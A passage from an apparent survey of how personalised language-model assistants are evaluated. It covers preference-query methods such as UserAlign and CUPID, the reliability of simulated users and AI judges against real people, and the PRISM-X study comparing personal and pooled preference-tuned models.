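Two of the researchers checked the simulated students' choices by making 204 comparisons themselves. They read the same profiles, questions and answers as the model and picked the answer they thought the student would prefer. They agreed with each other 69.6% of the time, while the model agreed with one of them 74.0% of the time and with the other 73.0%. The model's agreement with them was on average 3.9 points higher than their agreement with each other, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.5 to 10.0, so the model may be no better than a second person at matching a researcher's choices. When the two researchers agreed, the model chose the same answer 84% of the time.

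This is good evidence that the model interprets a profile much as a careful person does, but it isn't evidence that real students who fit the profile would make the same choices. Neither rater was such a student, and one of them had written the profiles. If the raters and the model rely on the same stereotype of how a nervous first-year likes to learn, they will agree even if the stereotype is false.

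CODuel again performed best when the whole experiment was repeated with a different model playing the students, removing 53–59% of the excess regret. But on Composite, its lead over the simple policy of showing everyone the same two styles shrank from 27 points to 8, as that policy removed 47% with the second model, compared with 17% with the first. The two models agreed on about 81% of comparisons, yet they produced populations with quite different amounts of shared taste. The ranking of methods on TutorDuel is therefore more trustworthy than any estimate of how much personalisation helps.

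### UserAlign: a search for one good answer

A system can also question the user before answering. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) introduce one such method, UserAlign, in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*. It takes one request, such as what to cook for dinner, and generates a pool of 20 answers, or 40 for image requests. The user then chooses between pairs until the system settles on a final answer. UserAlign learns the user's preferences from scratch for every request, even from the same user.

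UserAlign tracks every preference vector that fits the user's choices so far. In each comparison, the user chooses between the answer that currently looks best and the one that could beat it by the largest margin under any remaining vector. The choice rules out every vector that favours the rejected answer. The search ends when no remaining vector scores another answer higher than the current best by more than a set margin, and a smaller margin means more questions.

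The evaluation measures the number of comparisons and how often the user prefers the final answer to the model's default one (the win rate). In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini played users based on short descriptions. The table gives the win rate for no questions, one question, and two settings of the margin.

| Task | No questions | One question | Medium margin | Zero margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
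| Food | 54% | 75% | 100% after 11 | 99% after 19 |
| Travel | 59% | 74% | 95% after 12 | 100% after 21 |
| General questions | 52% | 65% | 85% after 5 | 96% after 21 |
| Images | 41% | 58% | 86% after 34 | 95% after 49 |

A single comparison raised UserAlign's win rate by 14 to 21 points. On food, a setting that averaged about two comparisons reached 85%. UserAlign's long searches are less impressive because, at the zero margin, it needed at least as many comparisons as a simple knockout. A knockout compares the winner of each comparison with the next answer, so it finds a consistent user's favourite among 20 answers in 19 comparisons, and among 40 in 39. UserAlign is therefore useful mainly for stopping early or searching larger pools. With 1,000 possible answers on food, it won 87% of the time after five comparisons and 97% after 20.

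UserAlign is fast because it assumes that users never choose against their own taste. A version that allowed for mistakes had reached 85% on food when the researchers stopped it at 199 comparisons. Pădurean and colleagues argue that people have clear and stable preferences in a short, specific task. But someone who picks their preferred answer nine times out of ten has a 35% chance of making no mistakes in ten comparisons, and one mistake can eliminate the vector that describes them.

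The researchers also tested UserAlign with 960 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks. Half acted out a description, and half followed their own preferences. The table shows win rates only for those who followed their own preferences. "Random questions" means the system chose the pairs at random and then estimated the person's tastes from the choices.

| Task | Comparisons | Random answer | Random questions | UserAlign |
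|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 5 | 44% | 73% | 79% |
| Food | 10 | 44% | 77% | 86% |
| Images | 10 | 42% | 78% | 80% |
| Images | 20 | 42% | 79% | 82% |

The participants clearly preferred answers chosen using their own comparisons to answers picked at random from the pool. It is less certain that UserAlign's careful choice of questions helped them. Its win rate was 9 points higher than the other questioning method's on food and 3 points higher on images, but each win rate has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so chance could explain these differences. The evidence is stronger with the role-players included, because UserAlign's average advantage at the end of the questioning was then about 8 points, with a standard error of 2.4.

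People were also harder to satisfy than the simulated users. After ten comparisons on food, UserAlign won 86% of the time with people's own preferences and 89% with role-players. With simulated users, it won every time after about 11 comparisons.

UserAlign's scores ignore the quality of the answers the user sees during the search, so ten pairs of poor answers score as well as ten pairs of good ones if both searches end in the same place. That suits someone choosing an image for a poster, who wants one result and expects to look at several candidates. It suits a student less well, because ten comparisons would mean reading up to 20 explanations before the tutor settled on one. Puech and colleagues did not run UserAlign on TutorDuel, but they tested CoLSTIM, which also learns each user from scratch, and it removed 28–33% of the excess regret.

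### Matching users to models

The same approach can help someone choose a model for long-term use. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) presents a method for people who cannot say in advance what they want from a model, and whose priorities may become clearer or shift as they try several. The method, CUPID, is unrelated to the CUPID benchmark in the previous section.

CUPID assumes that the user has several hidden objectives, such as low cost or high speed, and estimates how much each one matters. In every round, the user sees two models' responses and picks one. CUPID then updates this estimate, along with its estimate of how well each model serves each objective. It favours models that seem good or that it has little data on, and penalises expensive ones when the user is spending too fast for their budget. The user can also add a remark such as "I need a cheap model",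 which makes CUPID favour models that fit it.

In simulations with 25 OpenAI models, CUPID found a suitable one for all 20 simulated users, after an average of 1 to 2.4 rounds depending on the type of user. Without the remarks, it still always succeeded but took 1.6 to 4.2 rounds. A simpler method that usually picks the current favourites succeeded 80–100% of the time. The simulated users judged the models by specifications such as price and speed rather than by their responses, which makes the task much easier than judging quality.

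These simulations also do not test shifting objectives. Each simulated user had a fixed list of requirements and mentioned one unmet requirement at a time, so the system learned more about objectives that stayed the same. CUPID's belief update counts old and new choices equally, so if a user did change their mind, the new choices would first have to outweigh the old ones. A proper test would change the user's weights partway through and count the rounds until the system adapted.

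Nguyen and colleagues also had 51 people use CUPID alongside a method modelled on Chatbot Arena, without knowing which was which. Participants then rated the model each method chose. On staying within budget, 59% rated CUPID's choice higher and 12% rated it lower. This is unsurprising, because the other method ignored cost and participants saw the total spending before rating the models. On quality, 43% rated CUPID's choice higher and 33% rated it lower, and the median difference was zero. The study therefore supports the claim that CUPID saves money, but not the claim that it finds models people like better.

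Nguyen and colleagues suggest that CUPID helps most when users find their objectives hard to state. Among 15 participants who set their own goals for text, ten rated its choice higher on quality and two rated it lower. Among 14 who received explicit requirements, five rated it higher and eight lower. These results fit the suggestion, but neither is statistically significant.

### What remains unrealistic

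All three methods choose from a fixed menu, and regret measures only the distance to the best item on it. Some of TutorDuel's Composite students want a short definition combined with one small example, which none of the six styles is designed to provide. A system could reach the lowest possible regret on every question and still never give these students what they want. Real assistants can write a new answer that combines two styles. Puech and colleagues point to a method called T-POP, which steers the text as the model writes it, but it too learns each user's preferences from scratch. To score such methods, a benchmark would need to rate answers that nobody had written in advance, which a table of stored choices cannot do.

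TutorDuel's students also don't change in response to the tutor. Their favourite style can vary from question to question, which is more realistic than one fixed favourite, but nothing the tutor does affects their preferences or the 24 questions they ask. A real student who finally understood a definition might skip the next question or stop needing step-by-step help. Each student comes only once, so the test also cannot show whether a system remembers a returning user or notices that their tastes have changed.

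Finally, the users in these tests always answer. TutorDuel's students read two explanations and choose between them 24 times, and participants in the UserAlign study received $1.80 for a session of about seven and a half minutes. People using an ordinary assistant can ignore the request, and a student who responded to one question in four would supply six choices instead of 24. Those who respond may also differ from those who don't. If impatient users rarely make a choice, a system that learns from completed sessions will form its starting belief mostly from patient users, and may start by giving impatient new users long explanations.

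A more realistic test would let users skip comparisons and let the system show a single answer when a comparison would provide little new information. Simulated users could skip at different rates, and more often when the two answers are similar or the system has already requested several comparisons. Showing a single answer removes the floor, because the system no longer has to include a second-best one. Systems would then have to choose when to request a comparison as well as which answers to compare, and the score could include a small penalty for each comparison to account for the user's time.

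## Simulated users and AI judges as stand-ins for people

Language models simulated most of the users in the tests described so far, and they also scored many of the answers. A simulated user asks questions, replies to the assistant and chooses between answers, while an AI judge reads the result and rates it.

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) uses separate models to play a user with hidden preferences, act as the assistant under test, and judge whether the assistant's answer satisfies all of those preferences. TutorDuel has no separate judge, because the simulated students' choices determine the value of each answer.

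### Why benchmarks use them

Benchmarks use simulated users and AI judges mainly because human comparisons are expensive. Each group of TutorDuel students required 126,000 comparisons. If a person took one minute over each and earned $14 an hour, the rate that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid, one group would cost about $29,000, and each student would spend six hours choosing between explanations.

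Simulated users also make a test easier to repeat, as Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. A simulated student can start as a beginner with every tutor, which a person can't do after learning the chain rule from the first one. This advantage lasts only while the underlying model stays the same, since updates can change its behaviour.

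The third reason is privacy. Real chat histories contain details about people's health, work and families, and using them raises questions of consent even when the conversations are public. Researchers can publish an invented profile freely.

A simulated user has to reveal its preferences about as slowly as a person would, notice the same faults and make similar mistakes. If it reveals too much too soon, the method being tested gets evidence that real users would not have given. An AI judge has to give the higher score to the answer that the user would prefer. Random errors by the judge make methods look more alike than they are. For example, if a judge picks the user's preferred answer 80% of the time, regardless of which method produced it, a method that users prefer in 60% of comparisons will appear to win only 56%. A consistent bias towards answers that look personalised is worse, because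 it can make a method appear to win when users prefer the alternative.

### Real conversations and human verdicts

Zhang, Liu and August (2026) tested models against human judgement at three stages of personalisation in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*. A model first extracts facts and preferences about a user from past conversations, then selects the ones that matter for a new request, and then uses them in an answer. Three people recruited through Prolific, a site for finding study participants, judged the results of each stage.

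For the first stage, the researchers used conversations from 47 real users of WildChat and 30 simulated users from three benchmarks, including PrefEval and CUPID. Llama-3.3-70B listed each user's attributes, such as "user is a Java developer". The annotators found an additional 22% of the attributes problematic when the conversations were real. Of all the attributes they doubted or rejected, 54% were overgeneralisations, as when the model listed a user as learning French because of one translation request. Another 16% confused the task with the person, as when the model listed the marketing experience in a fictional cover letter as the user's own.

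Simulated conversations are probably easier than real ones because they are written to express a given profile. A benchmark that uses only simulated conversations will therefore overstate how well a method can learn about real people. The researchers corrected some of the errors by training a small classifier to flag unsupported attributes and having the original model revise them. In a trial with 250 attributes, this raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

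In the second stage, people and models labelled whether each of 3,969 attributes should affect the answer to a particular request. Each annotator marked about 20% as relevant, while the five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked 40–60%. In one example, a smaller model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music. The five models matched the annotators' majority verdict 53–72% of the time. Always answering "irrelevant" would have matched it about 80% of the time, but would have ruled out any personalisation.

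The models agreed with each other more than the people did. Average Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.60 between models, 0.43 between people, and only 0.30 between models and people. Agreement between two AI judges is therefore weak evidence that either is right. The same problem affects *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, which checked its judge by having other models vote on whether the judge had followed its instructions.

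For the third stage, the researchers gave each model the attributes that people had marked as relevant, so a poor choice of attributes could not affect the answers. The annotators compared each personalised answer with a generic one on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference. They rated 54.6% of the personalised answers equal to or worse than the generic ones, though the average rating was slightly above neutral. The five models then acted as judges and rated the same answers.

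| Who rated the answers | Average rating | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.376 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.362 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.182 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.111 |

Every judge overrated personalisation. Llama's ratings correlated best with people's but were also the most inflated, so a judge can rank answers relatively well and still greatly overstate the benefit of personalisation.

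The correlations look low partly because the three annotators disagreed with each other; their ratings correlated at only about 0.33. By a rough calculation, a fourth annotator's ratings would correlate at about 0.44 with the average of the other three, and a perfect predictor of their shared opinion would reach only about 0.77. The best judges were therefore not much worse than a fourth annotator would have been.

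### What AI judges reward by mistake

One cause of the inflated ratings is that some judges give credit for merely mentioning a personal detail. An answer might begin "Given your interest in machine learning" and continue exactly as it would for anyone else. Zhang and colleagues compared ratings of answers that did and did not mention a relevant attribute. Several open-weight judges rated the answers with mentions higher, while the human ratings differed by only 0.03 points. GPT-5.4's difference of −0.07 was close to that of the human raters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the answers with mentions 0.39 points lower, a much larger penalty than people applied.

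These comparisons involve different answers, so other differences in content may explain some of the gaps. A cleaner test would add an empty personal opening to a generic answer and check whether its score rises. APM's random mapping cancels this kind of bias on average.

The models that mentioned personal details more often in their own answers also tended to reward such mentions more when judging, with a correlation of 0.90 across only five models. If this pattern holds more widely, a benchmark whose judge comes from the same family as one of the tested models may favour that model's way of personalising.

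Other biases are unrelated to the user. AI judges tend to favour the answer they see first, so *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) randomised the order. Simulated users that choose between answers have the same bias. When Puech and colleagues varied the order and labels of TutorDuel's answers, the simulated student chose the same answer in all four versions of a comparison for only 54–55% of pairs. Averaging the four results cancels a consistent bias towards the first answer, but a benchmark that used only one version would record that bias as the student's preference.

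AI judges also seldom call a tie. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), outside annotators judged which of two systems a user would find more satisfying and answered "about the same" in 22% of their ratings. The two AI judges did so for 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs. A judge that never calls a tie records a win or a loss even when the user would not notice a difference.

### Asking the people being served

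Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) compared AI judges with real users in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*. They built MyScholarQA, which writes personalised research reports. It infers a researcher's profile from papers they select, proposes ways to tailor the report, such as adding a section on metrics, and applies those the researcher approves.

In a conventional test with simulated researchers, an AI judge that saw each researcher's profile chose the system's personalised proposals over generic ones 91–95% of the time. In a preliminary study, however, five real users liked the two kinds about equally often, around 60% of the time. Five people are too few for a precise comparison, but part of the difference also comes from the judge's task, which was to check whether the proposals matched the profile. A proposal can match someone's profile without being what they want for the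 question at hand.

The researchers then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each while they used the system with their own papers and questions. Participants were satisfied with 73% of the profile statements, proposals and resulting changes to the reports. Their complaints revealed nine common problems that the automatic measures had missed. For example, some profile statements generalised from one paper to all of a participant's work, and some proposals were so narrow that they would have excluded useful material.

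A test measured whether four AI judges could predict these complaints. The judges received the same material as the participants, a definition of each problem and six examples. For each output that a participant disliked, the test included two that the same person liked, one of them chosen for its similar style. Always guessing "liked" would therefore be right two thirds of the time, and no judge did significantly better. Giving the judges fewer examples or a simpler question didn't help.

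The judges' verdicts may still have been somewhat related to the participants' satisfaction. A judge that flagged half of the disliked outputs and a quarter of the liked ones would also be right two thirds of the time, but its verdicts would be too unreliable to replace a participant's.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had 87 people compare pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored memories about the person. In the 291 pairs where users had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memories 45% of the time. An AI judge with access to the same memories chose it 67% of the time. The judge agreed with the user in 59.6% of pairs, little better than the 55% it would have achieved by always choosing the answer without memories.

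These figures imply that the judge agreed with users about 80% of the time when they preferred the answer with memories, but only about 43% of the time when they preferred the one without. A benchmark using this judge would report that memories improved the answers, even though these users more often preferred the answers without them.

The researchers also trained a small reward model on users' choices. It reached 72.8% accuracy on people whose data it had not seen, so it had learned something general about when people welcome the use of memories. This may be close to the highest accuracy possible, because in the repeat test described earlier, participants made the same choice again for only 74% of their clear preferences. If participants were equally uncertain about every pair, a perfect predictor of each person's usual choice would be right about 85% of the time. If they were certain about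 some pairs and chose at random on the rest, it would be right 74% of the time. These estimates are based on only 46 repeated judgements.

### Why other studies find high agreement

Several studies report that AI judges agree closely with people. One is *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026), which uses questions from URS Bench, a collection of real requests to language models. Nine computer science graduate students made 419 comparisons between answers, choosing the more personalised and useful answer based on the same user profile the AI judge saw. The judge matched the majority choice 90% of the time.

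Other checks similarly had people and the AI judge apply the same criteria. In *Personalized RewardBench*, annotators and the judge used the same personalised rubric, a list of points that a good answer for that user should cover. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests assistants that operate a phone, compared human and AI verdicts on whether the assistant met each criterion in a rubric. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), six annotators followed the judge's guidelines.

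| Study | Whose verdicts the judge had to match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Annotators applying the user's rubric | 97.5% |
| *iPrefBench* | Annotators checking rubric criteria | 95.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Students shown the user's profile | 90% |
| *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* | Annotators following the judge's guidelines | 71–97% |
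| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* | Outsiders guessing which system the user would prefer | 76%, without ties |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The users themselves | 60% |
| Balepur and colleagues | The users themselves | No better than always guessing "liked" |

The percentages are not strictly comparable because the tasks differ in difficulty. In *Personalized RewardBench*, for instance, annotators gave the better answers an average score of 0.97 out of 1 and the worse ones 0.12, so most pairs were easy to tell apart. The pattern is still easy to explain, because a person and a model can both find the answer in the text when a profile or rubric settles the question, but whether a particular user likes an answer also depends on things nobody wrote down.

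Balepur and colleagues found that their automatic measures matched one researcher's answers 82–97% of the time on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a report carried out a proposal. In the same project, AI judges given the users' material could not usefully predict what those users would like.

Like the two-rater check on TutorDuel, the 90% agreement on URS Bench therefore concerns how a model reads a profile, not what a user wants. The test had no users to consult, because the profiles came from people's posts on Bluesky, a social network, and the questions came from other people.

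The annotators in *Re-Centering Humans* were outsiders too, because the researchers could not ask WildChat's anonymous users what they thought of the answers. The 54.6% figure therefore reflects three strangers' ratings of the personalised answers, and the users themselves might have rated them higher or lower. The annotators also had low agreement with each other, so using outsiders is not enough to produce high agreement. They saw the user's attributes but had no rubric that determined which answer was better, so they had to rely on their own sense of what such a person would like.

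Outside annotators would not solve the problem with AI judges, because they also lack information about the user. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024), models predicted people's preferences from descriptions of those people. The predictions agreed poorly with the people's actual preferences, but outside annotators did about as badly. When the models reported high certainty, they did better and surpassed the annotators. A benchmark could limit such a judge to those cases, although the remaining cases may include the unusual preferences that personalisation is meant to serve.

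*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found the same limitation in a different task. Social media users labelled the emotions they had meant to express in their own posts, and outside readers and language models then tried to identify those emotions. Agreement with the users' own labels ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, and the models did better than the human readers on most emotions.

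Outsiders also struggle to separate one quality from another. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of conversations with recommendation systems for *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*. Averaged ratings of usefulness and satisfaction were moderately reliable, but ratings of rapport were much less so. Many ratings meant to measure separate qualities reflected a single overall impression. This is a serious weakness in a benchmark that has to measure whether an answer was too long or too cold for a particular user.

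Giving the judge more evidence about the individual helps somewhat. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 trained annotators, who each made 100 or 200 judgements. A model received up to eight of one person's past choices and predicted that person's other choices. The best of many combinations of model and evidence beat a judge without this information by 9.9 percentage points, but picking the best result probably overstates the gain a benchmark could expect. People's explanations of their choices helped most, while records of how they had moved through the page often made predictions worse.

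The model had more trouble with people who often chose "neutral" or who disagreed with the majority. This is a problem for benchmarks, since users with minority tastes have the most to gain from personalisation. The approach is also somewhat circular, because a judge that could predict any user's choices from a few examples would already have solved much of the problem the benchmark sets. Researchers would still need the users' own verdicts to confirm that it had.

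### Testing the simulated users

A simulated user can write convincingly and still be useless for comparing assistants. Zhou and colleagues took a real session in which someone wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel, and had a simulated user make the same request to two AI agents. One agent delivered the image files, while the other supplied only text prompts for generating the images elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

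The researchers also tested four existing sets of measures for evaluating simulated users. They planted ten faults, such as telling a simulated user to favour one agent, approve broken work, stop early or pursue a different goal, and checked whether each set gave lower scores to the faulty versions. Two sets each detected six faults, one detected five and one detected none. All four missed the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' scores and ranks. One set's best measure almost always gave higher scores to groups of simulated users told to approve broken work than to ordinary groups.

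Another planted fault is a particular risk for personalisation. When researchers build a simulated user from a real conversation, the profile may record the person's annoyance with one assistant as a permanent trait. The simulated user will then keep criticising even an assistant that follows every request.

Zhou and colleagues propose their own measures, which check whether simulated users rank agents correctly, behave like real users as a group, and preserve each person's goals, requirements and manner. These measures detected all ten faults, but Zhou and colleagues designed both the faults and the measures, so faults planted by somebody else would be a stronger test.

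They applied these measures to six simulators on 351 real sessions. Each simulator's feedback was used to rank nine agents, which form 36 pairs. The best simulator, from the SimulatorArena project, produced a ranking that matched the one based on real users' reactions on about 30 pairs. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 matched on only about 26, and chance would give 18, although it resembled real users more closely than the SimulatorArena simulator did, both as a group and individually. Realistic behaviour is therefore not enough to show that a simulator can tell a good agent from a bad one. The ranking based on real users is also imperfect, because an AI judge labelled their reactions as satisfied or dissatisfied.

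A simulated user should also respond to what the assistant says. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real users' replies with simulated ones in WildChat conversations where the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. It defined pushback as doubting or rejecting what the assistant had said, or insisting on the original position.

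| Who replied | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| gpt-6-luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

The Claude figures come from about 200 conversations, in which real users' rates were 21% and 9%. Sonnet and Opus reacted to a challenge about as strongly as real users did, but they pushed back far too often in both situations. Correcting the overall rate would not help gpt-6-luna, because it pushed back equally often whether the assistant agreed with it or not.

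How often gpt-6-luna pushed back depended on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a position, gpt-6-luna pushed back 16% of the time if an AI judge considered the position correct and 58% of the time if the judge considered it incorrect. Real users pushed back 7% and 12% of the time, respectively. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed with part of the argument. The real user repeated the claim, but gpt-6-luna, playing that user, explained why the claim was wrong.

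Part of the difference after challenges depends on how one counts pushback. gpt-6-luna often claimed that the assistant had misunderstood the request instead of disputing the challenge. In a small sample, about half of these replies were another way of insisting. Counting them as pushback narrows the gap in sensitivity between simulated and real users from 12 percentage points to between 5 and 8.

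A simulator like gpt-6-luna can mislead a method that learns from complaints, because a real user's objection may reveal a preference or a firmly held view, while gpt-6-luna's is more likely to reveal a factual error. The same model played the students in TutorDuel. This result may not apply there, since choosing between two explanations is a different task from replying to an assistant. But if a simulated beginner notices errors that a real beginner would miss, it could choose an explanation for reasons the real student would not have.

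Showing gpt-6-luna real users' replies from similar conversations did not make it more sensitive to challenges. Huang also told it to use only the knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. This brought the difference between its two pushback rates close to that of real users, mainly because it less often corrected the position it was supposed to hold. It still disputed challenges about as often as before when the AI judge considered them wrong. Because the instruction described the behaviour being tested, the improvement may show only that the model followed the instruction. PRISM-X more directly compares real participants with their simulated twins.

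## A test with the same people whose data trained the model

PRISM-X measured the personalisation gain in September 2025 with 530 people from 52 countries. About two years earlier, they had given Kirk and colleagues conversations and ratings for PRISM. Each person talked to a model tuned on their own preferences, a model tuned on everyone's, and two others, without knowing which was which. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a simulated twin of each participant.

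### How the four models differed

The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024. The prompted model was a Llama model with basic facts about the participant, such as age and education, in its prompt. In a second version, the prompt also included the participant's own 2023 description of how an AI should behave and a summary of their past choices. The pooled model was the generic model tuned on PRISM's preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The personal model was the generic model tuned on the same data with P-DPO, a method introduced in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024).

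DPO needs no separate reward model. For each comparison in the data, it calculates a margin:

m = β × [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]

Here π is the probability that the tuned model would write an answer, π₀ is the same probability for the untuned model, and β is a constant, set to 0.5 in PRISM-X. The margin m replaces the score difference d in the Bradley-Terry rule, and training adjusts the model to maximise the probability of people's actual choices under that rule. For example, if tuning doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, m is 0.5 × log 4, or about 0.69, and the modelled probability of the person's choice rises from 50% to 67%.

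P-DPO adds a user embedding, which takes up the space of ten extra words in front of the prompt. In the version used for PRISM-X, the method learns ten shared embeddings and represents each user as a weighted blend of them. The part of the model that belongs to one person is therefore very small, which suits a dataset where the median person supplied 19 comparisons. The training objective has two halves:

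loss = −[α × log σ(m_user) + (1 − α) × log σ(m_generic)]

where σ(m) is the probability that the Bradley-Terry rule gives for a margin of m. The first margin, m_user, uses the person's own embedding. The second, m_generic, uses the same comparison with a generic embedding that all users share. PRISM-X set α to 0.5, so the halves count equally. If somebody prefers an answer that most people reject, their own embedding can move towards that taste while the generic one stays close to the majority. The generic embedding also gives the model a sensible default for new users.

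Both halves also adjust the shared language model's weights, so much of what training changes applies to every user. The pooled and personal models differ only in the user embedding and its training objective, so comparing them is a good way to measure the gain from personalisation.

P-DPO can learn individual preferences when they are simple and extreme. Li and colleagues took ten people's judgements of Reddit summaries and relabelled them so that seven people always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. For those three, the tuned model produced empty summaries, the shortest possible output. PRISM-X tested the method on people's real preferences, which are less clear-cut.

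### Conversations, measures and errors

Each participant had four rounds of conversation: one on any subject, one on emotional wellbeing, one on values and one on something controversial. PRISM had no wellbeing conversations, so the wellbeing round tested whether the effects of tuning carried over to an unfamiliar subject. In each round, the participant wrote an opening message, saw one answer from each model, and chose the answer they liked most and the one that felt most personalised. They then chatted with all four models at once for two minutes, sending each about three messages. The models had instructions to keep their answers to around 50 words.

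Afterwards, participants ranked the models and rated them from 0 to 100. They also bid up to $10 for a weekly subscription to each, under rules that made it best to bid what the subscription was worth to them. They learned at the end that no subscriptions were available. The researchers recorded which model each person replied to first and how much they wrote to each.

Technical failures affected 6.7% of conversations. Failing to answer the opening message lowered a model's rating by about 56 points, and the pooled model failed more often than the others. The main analysis therefore estimates the effect of failures separately from that of the model, with one term for first-turn failures and another for later ones.

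### What people preferred

The first row of the table covers the 1,984 rounds in which no model failed. The other rows are relative to the generic model.

| Measure | Personal | Pooled | Generic | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as best first answer | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Odds of being ranked first after the chat | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Rating, in points | +5.8 | +4.3 | 0 | −3.6 |
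| Weekly subscription bid | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | $0 | −$0.22 |

Tuning on human preferences clearly helped, by about the same amount on all four subjects. Tuning to the individual added little. People rated the personal model 1.46 points higher than the pooled model (95% confidence interval about 0.1 to 2.8). For comparison, one person's ratings typically vary by about 22 points for reasons the analysis does not explain. In the final rankings, the personal model came above the pooled one 51% of the time (interval 49% to 53%).

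The personal model's advantage in ratings also depends on how failures are handled. It would have been 4.0 points if the researchers had ignored them, but it falls to 0.9 when they drop the affected conversations, 0.7 when they drop whole rounds and 0.4 when they drop every participant who experienced a failure. The advantage in first choices is steadier. The odds of choosing the personal model were at least 11% higher than for the pooled model under every approach. But this difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

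In PRISM-X, the personal model ranked above the generic one 59% of the time, but the pooled model did so 58% of the time with no information about the individual. Without the pooled model, the result would have looked like a clear success for personalisation. Shenfeld and colleagues found a 67% win rate with volunteers but had no pooled model for comparison, so it is unclear how much of that rate came from personalisation.

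Li and colleagues found a much larger gain on PRISM with GPT-4o playing the users. Their closest version of P-DPO to the one in PRISM-X received no written profile. It beat a pooled model on 65% of 256 conversation turns, but on only 51% of a smaller set of 76. Ties counted as wins for both models, so two equally good models could each score above 50%. GPT-4o was also given the user's feedback on the conversation it was judging. These choices may explain more of the difference between the results than the use of an AI judge does, because GPT-4o also played the participants in PRISM-X's twin experiment, where it favoured the personal model only slightly or not at all.

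Participants could not reliably tell whether a model was personalised. In 79% of rounds, the answer that felt most personalised was also the favourite. When asked how likely each model was to know their preferences, people rated the pooled model 5.5 points higher than the generic one, although neither had any information about them. They rated the personal model 7.0 points higher than the generic one. A benchmark based on whether answers feel personal will therefore mostly measure how much people like them.

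The gain may be small for reasons other than people having nearly the same tastes. The data could be out of date, although 92% of participants agreed that their 2023 description of an ideal AI still reflected their preferences. Seeing their own words may have encouraged them to agree, and 47% made at least some edits when given the chance, though most edits were small.

Sparse data is a more likely cause, since 19 comparisons give little information about a person's taste across many subjects. Participants seemed willing to provide more data. They gave methods that use their ratings or stated preferences an average of 74 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with about 52 for methods that draw on demographics, chat history, psychological traits or physical reactions. The pooled model may also have suited these participants unusually well, because its training data included their own conversations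 and those of people who raised similar subjects.

PRISM-X never gave participants a model fitted to somebody else, so it is hard to say whether even the 1.46 points came from fitting individual tastes. The extra parameters in P-DPO might have produced a slightly better model for everyone. Giving each participant another person's embedding, or the generic one, would have tested this.

### Length, flattery and behaviour

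People preferred longer answers, and the two tuned models wrote the longest ones. Their first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. When the researchers held subject and style constant as far as possible, each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of an answer being chosen by 1.57. The next table compares the tuned models with the generic one before and after controlling for length.

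| Measure | Personal, before → after | Pooled, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of being the first choice | 1.46 → 1.14 | 1.31 → 1.02 |
| Odds of being ranked first | 1.70 → 1.19 | 1.60 → 1.19 |
| Rating, in points | +5.8 → +3.3 | +4.3 → +2.5 |

The researchers take the personal model's remaining lead over the generic model as a sign that individual tuning captures more than a taste for length. The comparison with the pooled model is weaker support for this. After the correction, the two tuned models are equal in the rankings and differ by about 0.7 points in the ratings. The personal model keeps its full lead over the pooled model only in first choices. The correction may also go too far. A longer answer can be better because it contains more, and people may write more to a model they already like, which lengthens the conversation.

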